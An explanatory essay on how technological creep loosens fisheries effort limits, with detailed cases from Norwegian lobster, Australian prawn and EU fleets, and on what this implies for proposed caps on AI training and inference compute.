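# Technological creep in fisheries and what it shows about limits on AI computation

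## Why a fixed limit on effort or computation loosens over time

Technological creep, which fisheries scientists also call effort creep, is the gradual rise in how many fish a crew can catch with one boat or in one day at sea as nets, engines, electronics and fishing skills improve. It matters most where a regulator protects a fish stock by limiting how much people fish, because the number of boats stays fixed while the boats keep improving. Researchers have proposed similar limits on artificial intelligence, which would cap the computation that developers may use to build or run AI models. These caps face the same difficulty because developers keep getting more out of each arithmetic operation, and they do so much faster than fishers improve their boats.

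### Limits on inputs and limits on outputs

Unregulated fishing tends to grow until the average boat barely covers its costs, and sometimes until the stock collapses. Governments can respond with an input control, which limits what goes into fishing, or an output control, which limits what comes out. *Input and Output Controls*, John Pope's chapter in a UN Food and Agriculture Organization guidebook for fishery managers, lists the usual input controls: limits on the number and size of vessels, the time they may fish, or the product of the two. The most common output control is the total allowable catch (TAC), a yearly limit on the tonnes taken from a stock. Another is a limit on how many fish an angler may take home in a day.

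A sensible catch limit depends on how many fish there are, and nobody can see them. Limiting the catch is therefore difficult, although it seems the direct way to leave enough fish in the sea. Pope points out that if a regulator means to let the fleet take half of the fishable stock but overestimates that stock by 100%, the limit will be as large as the entire stock. Better estimates take research cruises and laboratory work, and somebody must still check what the boats land and what they throw overboard.

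According to *Effort rights-based management* (Squires, Maunder and colleagues, 2016), fishing effort is sometimes cheaper to monitor than catch, because a regulator can count vessels, track them electronically and read their logbooks, while a catch limit may need observers on board. In the squid fishery around the Falkland Islands, boats transfer their catch to other ships at sea, which is hard to police, and this is one reason regulators limited effort there.

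Another attraction of an effort limit is that when the stock shrinks, the same number of days at sea brings in fewer fish, so the catch falls without anybody having to notice the decline or act on it. Under a fixed catch limit, the fleet instead takes a growing share of the shrinking stock. But an effort limit has this advantage only if a given amount of effort always corresponds to the same ability to catch fish, which Pope treats as a major requirement of any input control.

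### The catch equation

Fisheries scientists write the relation between fishing and catch as

C = qED

Here C is the catch, for example in tonnes a year. E is fishing effort in whatever unit the rule uses, such as days at sea. D is the average density of fish on the fishing grounds, and q is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. Squires and colleagues use the total stock instead of density, which simplifies the arithmetic and changes nothing important as long as density rises and falls with the stock.

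In an invented example, 100 boats each have a permit to fish 100 days a year, so E is 10,000 days. The stock is 50,000 tonnes, and one day's fishing by one boat removes 0.002% of it, so q is 0.00002. The fleet then takes 20% of the stock, or 10,000 tonnes, at one tonne per boat per day.

That 20% is the fishing mortality, F, the rate at which fishing removes fish from the stock, and it equals q multiplied by E. (Specialists usually express F as an instantaneous rate; Squires and colleagues also use the simple share when they explain the equation.) A regulator who wants F to stay at 20% must permit F/q days, here 0.2 divided by 0.00002. The method is appealing because the regulator doesn't need to know how many fish there are, as they would to set a catch limit, but they do need to know q, which measures how good the boats are at catching fish.

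Analysts often treat catchability (q) as a constant. *Optimal fishing effort for commercial catfish (Clarias gariepinus) fishery*, a study of a fishery in Lake Malawi, uses a model that makes this assumption. It may do little harm over a season or two, but it is a poor assumption over decades.

### How the limit loosens

Nominal effort is effort measured in the units the rule uses. Effective effort is nominal effort multiplied by how efficient each unit has become relative to a base year. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* (Rousseau, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) reports both for the world's fishing fleets. Its nominal effort is the engine power of the active vessels multiplied by their days at sea. Its effective effort is that figure multiplied by technological creep since 1949, so the two are equal in 1949 and diverge afterwards.

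Gains in fishing power, meaning how much a vessel catches relative to a standard vessel on the same stock, compound over time. If a fleet stays at 100 boats and fishing power rises by 3% a year, which is within the range that most published estimates cover, the fleet has the power of 103 base-year boats after one year and about 134 (100 × 1.03¹⁰) after ten. The register still lists 100 boats, and no owner has broken a rule. At 2% a year the fleet's power doubles in about 35 years, and at 4% in about 18. Deng Palomares, who manages the research project Sea Around Us, said in a University of British Columbia article that ten boats have the power of twenty a generation later, and of forty a generation after that.

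In the invented fishery, q grows by 3% a year and is 34% higher after ten years. The permits still total 10,000 days, but F has risen from 20% to about 27%. Licensing 34 more boats, with no change in q, would have raised F by the same amount.

Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, a working paper for scientists who assess tuna stocks, gives reasons to accept a constant yearly percentage as a rough model of creep, even though a new sonar or net arrives all at once. Studies of dozens of other technologies found that performance fluctuates around an exponential trend, and crews need years to learn to use new equipment well, so the gains arrive gradually. Creep is not inevitable, though. Hoyle cites the Dutch herring fisheries of the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries, where the law prevented technical change and almost none took place for more than 300 years.

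Some technological creep is a response to the effort limit itself. Owners who may not add boats or fishing days spend their money on whatever the rule doesn't restrict, such as a wider net on a boat of fixed size. Economists call this input substitution. How much of it shows up as creep depends on the unit the rule uses to measure effort. Hoyle gives the example of a vessel that sets its gear more times in a day. Each unit of effort then catches more if the rule counts days, but if it counts sets, catchability hasn't changed and the vessel is using up its allowance faster.

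### How creep hides a falling stock

Dividing both sides of the catch equation by E gives

C/E = qD

The left-hand side is catch per unit of effort, or CPUE. It costs little to calculate because the figures come from the fishers' own records, and regulators who cannot afford independent surveys often use it to gauge how many fish there are. While q stays constant, CPUE rises and falls with the density of fish. Once q begins to rise, CPUE overstates the stock by more each year.

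Suppose the stock in the invented fishery fell from 50,000 tonnes to about 37,200 over the ten years in which q rose by 34%. The logbooks still show a catch of 10,000 tonnes, at one tonne per day, as they did in the first year, even though a quarter of the fish have gone and the fleet is removing a larger share of what remains. The effort limit was attractive because the catch would fall automatically as the stock fell, but the rise in q has cancelled that fall.

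Something similar happened in Norway's coastal lobster fishery, where monitoring relies on catch rates that volunteer commercial fishers have reported since 1928. Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (*Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*, 2022) used 39 interviews to find out which traps fishers had used in each decade, then fished with old and new designs to compare them. The two older traps, which have a single chamber, caught an average of 0.22 and 0.28 lobsters per haul. The two newer traps, which have a second chamber that makes escape harder, caught 0.75 and 0.88. The uncorrected index of lobster abundance rose by 8% between 1980 and 2019, but it fell by 57% when corrected for the change in traps.

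Those two figures, put into the equation, imply that q grew about two and a half times in forty years. The exact multiple is somewhat uncertain because the trap experiment was small, with 157 lobsters from 326 hauls. The increase itself does not seem to be in doubt, and the true creep may well be larger, since Kleiven and colleagues corrected only for the traps and had no data on satellite navigation, echo-sounders or stronger engines.

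CPUE can also mislead when boats have not improved. If fish gather in schools that skippers can find, catch rates stay high while the stock falls. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability and write it as CPUE = αD^β, where D is abundance and β is below 1. Creep, by contrast, is a rise in α over time. Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, compared 297 series of catch rates with independent trawl surveys and found average values of β between 0.64 and 0.75 for the groups of fish they examined. At a β of 0.7, halving the stock lowers CPUE by only about 38%.

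### The same problem with computation

Developers train an AI model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well on data. Running the finished model is called inference. Both training and inference consist of arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that FLOP measure the work that went into a training run, while FLOP/s measure how fast a machine or a cluster of machines can work.

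A training compute cap limits the total operations developers may use to build a model, and an inference rate cap limits the operations per second they may use to run models. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for both in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, and counts data preparation and fine-tuning towards the training total. One reason to add an inference cap is that developers can make a trained model more capable by using more computation each time it runs, a gap in training limits that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four give numerical thresholds, and two of those four set hard ceilings on both FLOP/s and total FLOP.

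The case for counting operations is much like the case for counting boats. Proponents worry about what an AI system can do, but that is hard to measure in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes limits based on the resulting system's capabilities as preferable, but uses computation as an "available proxy". Aguirre likewise considers computation far easier to control than the abilities of complex and unpredictable software.

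Permitted computation corresponds to effort, E, in the catch equation. Compute efficiency, the AI performance that developers get from a given number of operations, corresponds to q. When developers find a training method that needs half the operations for the same performance, they can reach a level under an unchanged cap that previously required twice the permitted computation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes growth in the number of operations a dollar buys from growth in the performance each operation yields. Only the second acts as creep on a cap in FLOP. Cheaper chips let more developers afford to reach the cap, much as cheaper fuel lets more boats use all their permitted days, but they don't make each permitted operation achieve more. If the rule counted chips instead of operations, faster chips would be creep too, so the choice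 of unit matters for the same reason it does with days and sets.

A fixed limit loosens much faster for AI computation than for fishing effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the gain in performance per operation at about threefold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at threefold, a fixed cap loosens in one year by as much as an effort limit does in about 37 years of 3% creep. If a regulator waits ten years to revisit the limit, 3% creep makes a fixed number of boats about a third more powerful, while threefold annual gains would multiply what a training compute cap allows by about 59,000.

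It is less clear what corresponds to the catch and to the stock. The catch could be the capability of the resulting models or the harm they do, but nothing in AI obviously runs down with use as a fish stock does. The fishery record makes it easier to judge how much this weakens the comparison.

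## Choosing what to limit in a fishery

A regulator who wants to limit fishing effort has to choose a unit to measure it in. Regulators have counted boats and hooks, measured hulls, engines and nets, and limited the days a boat may spend at sea. They want to control the share of the stock that the fleet removes, but each of these units covers only part of what determines that share. Owners can still enlarge or improve everything else.

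| Unit in the rule | What owners can still increase | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vessels | Hull, engine, nets, electronics, days at sea | The list of licences |
| Length or tonnage | Engine, nets, electronics, days at sea, the shape of the hull | The hull, and again after a refit |
| Engine power | Nets, electronics, days at sea | The engine, repeatedly, because its settings can change |
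| Length of net | Engine, electronics, days at sea, the width of the net's opening | The nets, which crews can change easily |
| Days at sea | Everything on board, and the hours of fishing in each day | Departures and returns |
| Kilowatt-days | Nets, electronics, the hours of fishing in each day | The engine, departures and returns |
| Hooks | Hook design, bait, the choice of fishing ground | The gear, each time the crew sets it |

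### Boats, engines, nets and days

If the rule counts only vessels, an owner can replace a small old boat with a large new one, so regulators often limit size as well. But a builder can alter the width, depth and hold of a 50-foot boat until it performs like a 70-foot one, according to a survey of marine architects cited in *Measurement issues*, an appendix by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization on ways of measuring fishing fleets. Tonnage, which measures enclosed volume, is also an imperfect measure, because two boats with identical hulls can have different registered tonnages if their interiors differ.

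Engine power is closer to the act of fishing, at least for trawlers, which drag a net through the water, but limiting it leaves the net unrestricted. *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries* (Eigaard 2010) gives the example of twin trawling, in which a boat tows two nets side by side. A 500-horsepower boat with twin trawls sweeps a path about a third wider than a single-net boat of the same power. Over roughly 25 years, twin trawls became normal in many fisheries for bottom-living fish, and limits on engine power did nothing to slow their adoption.

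Marchal, Andersen and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality*, interviewed people in French, Danish and Basque fleets about changes to boats and gear over several decades. They found that catch rates may depend substantially on details officials do not usually record, such as gear type, the length of net used in a day, crew size and the number of winches. Fishing effort generally tracked fishing mortality better when they adjusted it for such details.

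A regulator could respond by limiting the gear itself. FAO notes two objections to measuring the length of a trawl net: the area the net sweeps depends more on how wide it opens than on how long it is, and crews can change nets fairly easily. Limiting the number of hooks has a similar problem, because it doesn't restrict changes in hook design. In the Pacific halibut fishery, where boats set long lines of baited hooks, the fleet's capacity to catch halibut practically doubled when fishers replaced J-shaped hooks with circular ones.

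Limits on time leave owners free to improve everything on board, and regulators must also decide which time to count. A day away from port includes travelling, searching for fish, setting the gear and handling the catch. Eigaard reports on interviews with about a tenth of the skippers in two Danish fleets. Their main reasons for investing in their boats were to catch more and to spend less of their time at sea on anything other than fishing. A boat that reaches the grounds faster can fish for more of each permitted day. Counting trips is worse, because a small boat may make many short trips while a large one makes a few long ones.

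The extra daily sets in Hoyle's example can greatly increase a boat's catch. If a boat with 100 permitted days goes from two sets a day to three, and each set catches as much as before, creep raises its yearly catch by half. Under a limit of 200 sets, the boat would use up its allowance in 67 days and catch no more than before. Better sonar that raises the catch in every set would count as creep under both limits.

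Some regulators limit a combination of measurements. The United Kingdom has used vessel capacity units, which equal a boat's length times its breadth, both in metres, plus 0.45 times its engine power in kilowatts. This formula lets an owner trade size for engine power at a fixed rate. On a boat six metres wide, 20 extra kilowatts use nine units, as much as 1.5 metres of length, and the owner can choose whichever adds more to the catch. Limits on kilowatt-days similarly let an owner trade engine power for time at sea.

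None of these units includes skill. FAO cites researchers who consider the captain's skill the most important part of a vessel's capacity after its size and gear.

### Hull, engine and net in Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery

The Northern Prawn Fishery covers about 771,000 square kilometres off Australia's tropical coast, where boats trawl mainly for banana prawns and tiger prawns. Its regulators have changed the unit of effort more than once. Kompas, Grafton and colleagues (2009) describe these changes and their effect on the boats in *Development of methods and information to support the assessment of economic performance*.

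In 1984, as owners replaced old boats with new ones and effort rose, regulators introduced two kinds of unit. A B-unit gave the right to operate one boat. A-units measured the boat's capacity, at one unit per cubic metre of hull below deck and one per kilowatt of engine power. Two years later, research data showed a serious decline in brown tiger prawns in the western Gulf of Carpentaria, and a buyback scheme began to retire units. By April 1993, after voluntary sales and a compulsory surrender, 53,844 A-units and 132 B-units remained, and the fleet had shrunk from 216 boats to 132.

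A-units measured a boat's hull and engine but not its nets. For most of the 1990s, the average boat's A-units fell while its headrope, the rope along the upper edge of the net's mouth, grew longer, so owners were towing more net with less hull and engine. In July 2000 the regulators replaced A-units with a limit on total headrope length, which they cut by 15% at the changeover, with further cuts of 25% in 2002 and 2005.

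To find out what this input substitution did to the boats, Kompas and colleagues used 853 observations of 138 vessels between 1990 and 2000, which together landed almost 40% of the banana prawns each year. They estimated a stochastic production frontier, which is a statistical estimate of the most a boat could catch with the inputs it has:

Y = f(x) · eᵛ · TE

Here Y is the boat's catch and x stands for its inputs, such as fishing days, engine power and headrope length. v covers luck, such as good or bad weather, and can be positive or negative. TE is technical efficiency, a number between 0 and 1. A boat that caught 70 tonnes but could have caught 100 with the same inputs in that season's conditions has a technical efficiency of 0.7. The model also estimates which features of a boat are associated with low efficiency.

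In the estimated frontier, potential catch rises with fishing days (exponent 0.72), engine power (0.38) and headrope length (0.44). A 10% increase in either headrope length or engine power therefore adds about 4% to the potential catch. A limit on engines alone was easy to offset, because a boat that gave up 10% of its engine power could restore its potential catch with a headrope about 9.5% longer.

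In practice the exchange was less favourable. In the second part of the model, boats with larger hulls and stronger engines came closer to their potential catch, while boats with longer headropes fell further short of it. Average technical efficiency dropped from 75.1% in 1994 to 68.2% in 2000. Kompas and colleagues conclude that the limit on A-units pushed owners into a worse combination of inputs, which lowered their profits without controlling effort.

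The estimates for hull size and engine power are fairly precise, but the one for headrope length is less certain. It is 2.20 with a standard error of 1.16, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but narrowly misses significance in a two-sided one. The whole fleet was under the same limits, so there were no unrestricted boats to compare it with, and something else may have contributed to the fall in efficiency. The analysis also covers only banana prawns, which gather in dense groups that crews can spot from the surface. Extra net may be worth more to a crew trawling for tiger prawns.

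Technical efficiency can fall without boats catching fewer prawns per day. Estimates confirm that fishing power in the fishery rose over the long run. Hoyle explains this by dividing productivity growth into technical change, which raises the most a boat could catch, and efficiency change, which moves a boat closer to that maximum or further from it. Satellite navigation raised the maximum for everybody. The longer nets gave owners another way to use the technology they already had, but left them further below what their boats could have achieved.

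The most useful way to tell input substitution from the rest of creep is to ask whether changing the limited unit would stop it. Both raise the catch per permitted unit, so a regulator who looks only at catch rates can't separate them. A regulator can stop a particular substitution by counting the neglected input, as Australia's did with headropes. Better navigation, however, makes a metre of headrope more productive just as it made a kilowatt more productive, so the regulator has to lower the limit to offset it.

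Counting an input that the rules had left out may also lead owners to expand another. Kompas and colleagues expected owners to respond to the headrope limit with larger hulls and stronger engines, which the rule no longer counted. They had a precedent in the 1987 rule that made boats tow two nets instead of four, after which fishing power recovered from its initial drop within four years. In 2006 regulators let owners choose other net arrangements but cut the headrope allowance of those who did by 10%, in effect correcting for a difference that total headrope length did not capture.

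Kompas and colleagues treat this history as an argument against all input controls. They describe the regulator as constantly competing with every operator's inventiveness, and expect the fishery to wind down through repeated cuts. That prediction seems too pessimistic about the prawns. *A Retrospective Evaluation of Sustainable Yields for Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery* (Wang and Wang, 2012) reports that both species of tiger prawn, which scientists had judged overfished in 2002, recovered to much higher levels within a few years of large cuts in fishing effort. The regulator accepted a 33% increase in total gear for the 2008 tiger prawn season. Wang and Wang think the cuts went too far, and that the buyback that reduced the fleet from 89 boats in 2005 to 55 in 2009 may have been unnecessary.

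The economic objection still holds despite this recovery. Australia's regulator had a duty to make the fishery economically efficient, and the A-unit limits worked against that by leading owners to fish with an awkward combination of small engines and long nets. If the regulator's only aim had been to leave more prawns in the sea, this combination might not have mattered, and it would even have helped a little by reducing the catch.

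### Registered kilowatts in the European Union

The European Union limits capacity on a much larger scale. Its fisheries policy caps the tonnage and engine power of each member state's fleet, and most of its effort limits, including several days-at-sea rules, also depend on engine power.

Eigaard reproduces a European Commission chart in which the fleet's registered engine power declines from 1992. A second line on the chart shows the fleet's effective capacity growing over the same period, on the assumption that each kilowatt becomes 3% more effective every year.

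The 3% is an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the gain is 3% a year, the fleet would have to cut its kilowatts by 2.9% a year, or about 36% over fifteen years, to keep its effective capacity constant. If the gain is 1% a year, a cut of about 14% over the same period would be enough. Someone who knows only that registered power has fallen can't tell whether the fleet catches more or less than before.

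The fall in kilowatts probably also overstates how much fishing power left the fleet. Eigaard points out that the boats given up under capacity reduction schemes are often the oldest and least efficient, and that some were about to stop fishing anyway. In its 2026 notice *Commission launches new study on fishing fleet capacity and sustainability*, the European Commission acknowledges that the decline in fleet size and engine power has not fully corrected the imbalance between the fleet and the fish available. It often links the remaining imbalance to weak economic performance caused by rising costs, volatile markets and pressure on stocks, so the notice does not show that creep is responsible.

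All of these calculations use registered kilowatts, and many of the registered figures are wrong. In 2019 a study for the Commission reported on physical engine checks aboard 68 vessels in 14 member states. Measured power exceeded certified power in about half of the checks, and some other vessels showed indirect signs of breaking the limits, Changeur reported in *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*. The study described misreporting as a "widespread phenomenon", according to the Irish Examiner's *EU states failing to monitor fishery engine power*.

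Ireland's fisheries authority told the magazine Afloat that specialist inspectors had chosen the vessels. They may well have chosen boats that looked suspicious, and the sample is small, so we can't conclude that half of all European fishing boats have understated engines. The inspections do show that owners can exceed their declared power and that national authorities often fail to notice.

A limit in kilowatt-days gives owners an incentive to under-declare engine power. For example, an owner with a 250-kilowatt engine and an allowance of 20,000 kilowatt-days can fish for 80 days if they declare the engine's true power. If they declare 200 kilowatts, they can fish for 100 days, and the boat actually uses 25,000 kilowatt-days.

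Illegally under-declaring engine power can look the same in the data as technological creep, which can happen without anyone breaking the rules. If owners always understate their engines' power by the same proportion, the registered total is too low but its trend is correct. If more owners understate power as the limits tighten, each registered kilowatt appears to catch more every year, even if the technology has not improved.

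Measuring an engine's power properly is laborious. The European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power* (2025) describes how inspectors should measure the turning force and speed of the propeller shaft, then correct the result for energy lost in the gearbox. The load on the engine also changes with wind, waves, water depth and the position of the fishing gear. Some boats are designed in a way that makes it impossible to measure the shaft.

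A correct measurement of engine power can later become wrong. Owners are allowed to install an engine capable of more than its certified power if its parts or settings have been altered to keep it within the certified limit. A mechanic may be able to undo the change, and the certificate would then understate the engine's power. The European Commission therefore recommends seals or electronic protection on the settings, and unannounced inspections. It also tells member states to treat boats under kilowatt-day limits as a higher risk when choosing which boats to examine.

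From January 2028, new EU rules will allow continuous monitoring of engine power to replace these inspections on boats with an approved system for measuring and recording it. Authorities would then check the recorded data. This should catch an owner who changes the engine settings after an inspection, though it also gives owners a reason to tamper with the monitor.

### Closer to the catch, harder to check

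Owners have fewer ways to raise the catch within their allowance when the limited unit is closer to the moment the gear takes the fish. A limit on boats leaves them free to add engine power, nets and fishing time. A limit on days prevents them from adding days, but crews can still catch more by travelling faster or handling the catch more quickly. Under a limit on sets or hours of trawling, crews no longer gain by reaching the fishing ground sooner, and can raise the catch mostly through better gear and better knowledge of where the fish are.

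The regulator then has to know what each crew does at sea. Counting boats requires a register, and counting days requires a record of when each boat leaves and returns. Counting sets or hooks requires an observer, a camera or a reliable logbook. Hoyle notes that scientists assessing stocks and regulators limiting effort face different constraints when they define effort. Scientists can recalculate effort using the number of sets in old logbooks. But once a crew's allowance depends on its logbook, the skipper can make money by leaving sets out.

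A regulator can choose a unit that covers nearly everything on board. FAO describes a Danish study that measured fleet capacity by the insured value of the vessels, because new electronics and hydraulic equipment had made tonnage and horsepower poor measures of it. Insured value usually rises when an owner installs something new. The researchers used it only to describe the fleet, and as a legal limit it would give owners a reason to underinsure their boats.

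A regulator may therefore do better with a crude unit that inspectors can verify than with a precise one that they can't. If the register of boats is accurate and each boat's fishing power grows by about 3% a year, the regulator can estimate that growth and reduce the number of boats to match. Fishing power per unit may grow more slowly with a finer unit, but if misreporting is widespread, the regulator will be unsure how much fishing effort there was to begin with. Australia's prawn regulators limited boats, headrope length and the fishing season together. Combining limits leaves owners fewer ways to compensate, but it takes more inspection and gives them less freedom to choose the cheapest way to fish.

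## Choosing what to limit in AI

A regulator who wants to limit AI development can count chips, electrical power, money or arithmetic operations. As with boats and hooks, each of these covers only part of what determines the result. For a training run, the parts multiply together:

effective computation = N × s × u × t × e

Here N is the number of chips, s is the top speed of each chip in FLOP/s, u is the share of that speed developers achieve in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Their product is the number of operations. Multiplying it by e, the compute efficiency relative to a base year, gives effective computation, the counterpart of effective effort in a fishery.

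Suppose a law limits each developer to 10,000 chips. Over the next few years, chips become twice as fast, and better training methods get the same performance from a third of the operations. Effective computation rises sixfold under the chip limit. If the law limited total operations instead, effective computation would rise threefold, because faster chips would only let the developer use up the allowance sooner.

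| Unit in the rule | Improvements that loosen the limit | What developers can still increase |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Faster chips, better use of each chip, compute efficiency | The length of the run |
| Electrical power | Chips and cooling that need less energy, compute efficiency | The length of the run |
| Spending | Cheaper chips and electricity, compute efficiency | The use of equipment they already own |
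| Total training operations | Compute efficiency | Computation used to run the model |
| Operations per second in use | Compute efficiency | Computation used in training, hours of running |

Electrical power is an attractive thing to limit because a large data centre can't easily hide how much it draws. But the same amount of power supports more AI as equipment improves. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reports that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Some of that cut may reflect cleaner electricity, but any fall in the energy needed per prompt would let a company answer more prompts within the same power limit. A spending limit loosens whenever prices fall, and a company that makes its own chips can also choose their price.

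Limiting operations avoids these problems, but the term needs a careful definition. Bornstein and Bedi put the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 134 trillion FLOP/s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts it at 989 trillion. The higher figure is for circuits that specialise in the matrix arithmetic AI depends on. A regulator who estimated operations from the lower figure could underestimate them by a factor of about seven.

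Because chips can do lower-precision arithmetic faster, the draft also counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. Developers who switch to 8-bit arithmetic therefore can't count each operation as half of one.

### Two proposed ceilings

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes limiting the computation behind any output of an AI model to 10²⁷ FLOP and the rate at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed would reach that rate, and a system running at that rate would take 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations.

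When Aguirre wrote in early 2025, no developer had used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model. Aguirre proposed the ceiling to prevent superintelligence, and proposed liability and safety rules for less powerful systems. Leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Fisheries managers use the term "latent effort" for permitted effort that nobody is using. Aguirre's ceiling initially left a good deal of latent effort, which developers have since used.

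The MIRI draft sets its ceiling a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Some existing models needed more than this, such as V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft sets the ceiling low to leave "some breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress".

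The two proposed limits, 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, differ by a factor of a thousand, which is equivalent to a little over six years of creep if compute efficiency rises threefold a year. After that time, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP will match what 10²⁷ FLOP achieved in the base year.

The draft also limits chips, because inspectors can find chips more easily than they can count operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, so a chip that works twice as fast counts as two, and faster chips don't loosen the limit. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years, at full speed, to perform 10²⁴. A forbidden training run would therefore be very slow for a developer who stayed within the cluster limit to avoid inspection.

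Compute efficiency weakens this safeguard too. If the number of operations needed for a job falls to a third each year, a cluster a third the size can do that job in the same time. Regulators would then have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than one chip after three. The MIRI researchers foresee that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they object to monitoring them even if it were possible.

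### How the proposals provide for revision

Both proposals allow regulators to lower the ceilings, but neither includes a schedule for doing so. Aguirre's limits are "adjustable as appropriate". An international agency could lower the computation limit "if necessary to compensate for better algorithms etc." or raise it if that seemed safe. The agency would agree on the limits with the member countries, which would give them legal force. Aguirre concedes that if the most capable systems gain efficiency as fast as image recognition did, a computation limit would not be useful "for very long".

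Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would propose changes to the thresholds. Its director-general could change them immediately where "inaction poses a security risk", but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either country could undo an emergency cut to the thresholds by withholding its approval for thirty days.

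*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another draft treaty, by Miotti and Wasil, whose members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Regular meetings make the problem harder to forget. But at threefold annual gains, the limit would still loosen threefold between yearly meetings, and the members may decide to leave the threshold unchanged.

In addition to revision, the MIRI researchers would restrict research into better training methods and allow training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only methods on an approved list. The closest precedent in fishing is the Dutch herring law that prevented technical change for centuries. One reason to go this far is that efficiency can jump without warning. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to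 two years of ordinary progress. An annual correction based on the average trend would not account for such a jump until after it happened.

A research ban is harder to check than a limit on chips. The draft would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and argues that this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The monitored training runs should also help, because inspectors would see how much capability developers were getting from a known number of operations.

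### Moving computation to where the rule doesn't count it

If a limit covers only training, developers can still let a finished model work longer on a problem, or have it produce many solutions and keep the best. This is input substitution, like fitting a longer net to a boat whose engine power is limited.

The MIRI draft leaves this route largely open because it restricts methods that change a model's internal numbers, but not methods such as prompting that leave them unchanged. The draft acknowledges this gap and cites OpenAI's o-series, models that spend more computation on reasoning before they answer, as an early sign that training may matter less. It says that if a model that could do catastrophic harm already existed, governments would have to control inference as well, which "would require more invasive measures". The draft's ceiling therefore depends on governments acting before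 anyone trains such a model.

The draft does block another way around the ceiling. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many are free to download. A developer could keep training one of them and end up well beyond what the ceiling allows for a new model. The draft therefore limits additional training of models that predate the agreement to 10²³ FLOP.

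Aguirre addresses substitution by counting more of the computation behind each output. Besides training and data preparation, the total includes the computation that produced the output itself. If a small model learned from the answers of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. A developer who has used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on training would have 10²⁶ left for any single answer. When a system builds on its own earlier outputs, the computation behind them keeps adding to the total until a human significantly changes the input. A system running at the maximum rate without such a change would use up the allowance in less than four months.

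The rate limit would constrain a giant system working at great speed, but it leaves plenty of room to substitute inference for training. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical query to a large model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Together, those prompts would use about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than a quarter of what Aguirre would allow a single system. Reasoning models need more computation per query, but even at a hundred times as much, the limit would permit 1,250 queries per second.

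Developers could also divide their work so that no part exceeds a limit. Aguirre treats connected neural networks and other software as one system, so a regulator would have to decide when two programs are connected. The MIRI researchers face the same question with chips. They propose counting chips as one cluster if the chips are in the same place, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second or work on a task together.

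The proposals also differ on whether to count failed attempts. Aguirre's count leaves out discarded trial models, so a developer could train a hundred models just under the ceiling and keep the best. This resembles a limit on sets in a fishery, which lets a crew search for fish as long as it likes. The MIRI draft, by contrast, counts large searches for good training settings as part of the run.

### Limits that reward efficiency

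A limit on computation may also speed up the efficiency gains that make it less effective. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls on AI chips gave Chinese developers a strong reason to economise. DeepSeek then matched leading models at a fraction of the cost, partly by running only part of the model for each piece of text. This example gives the argument some support, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the controls. Companies with plenty of chips also want to cut their electricity bills, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done without the restrictions.

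The two authors want to strengthen this incentive. In January 2026 they proposed a cap-and-trade system for the computation companies use to run AI. In such a system a regulator hands out a limited number of allowances, and companies that need fewer can sell the rest. The simplest version they describe gives each company

A = γH

where H is the company's past use and γ is a fraction below one that reduces the allowances over time.

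Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. Getting the same performance from fewer operations helps with both aims. If the aim is to limit what AI can do, the same efficiency gain is technological creep, and the system would pay developers to find more of it. A safety regulator could still let companies trade allowances, so that computation went to whoever valued it most, but would probably have to lower the total faster.

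### Thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold in FLOP, but developers may legally exceed it. The Act treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, one of these duties is adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

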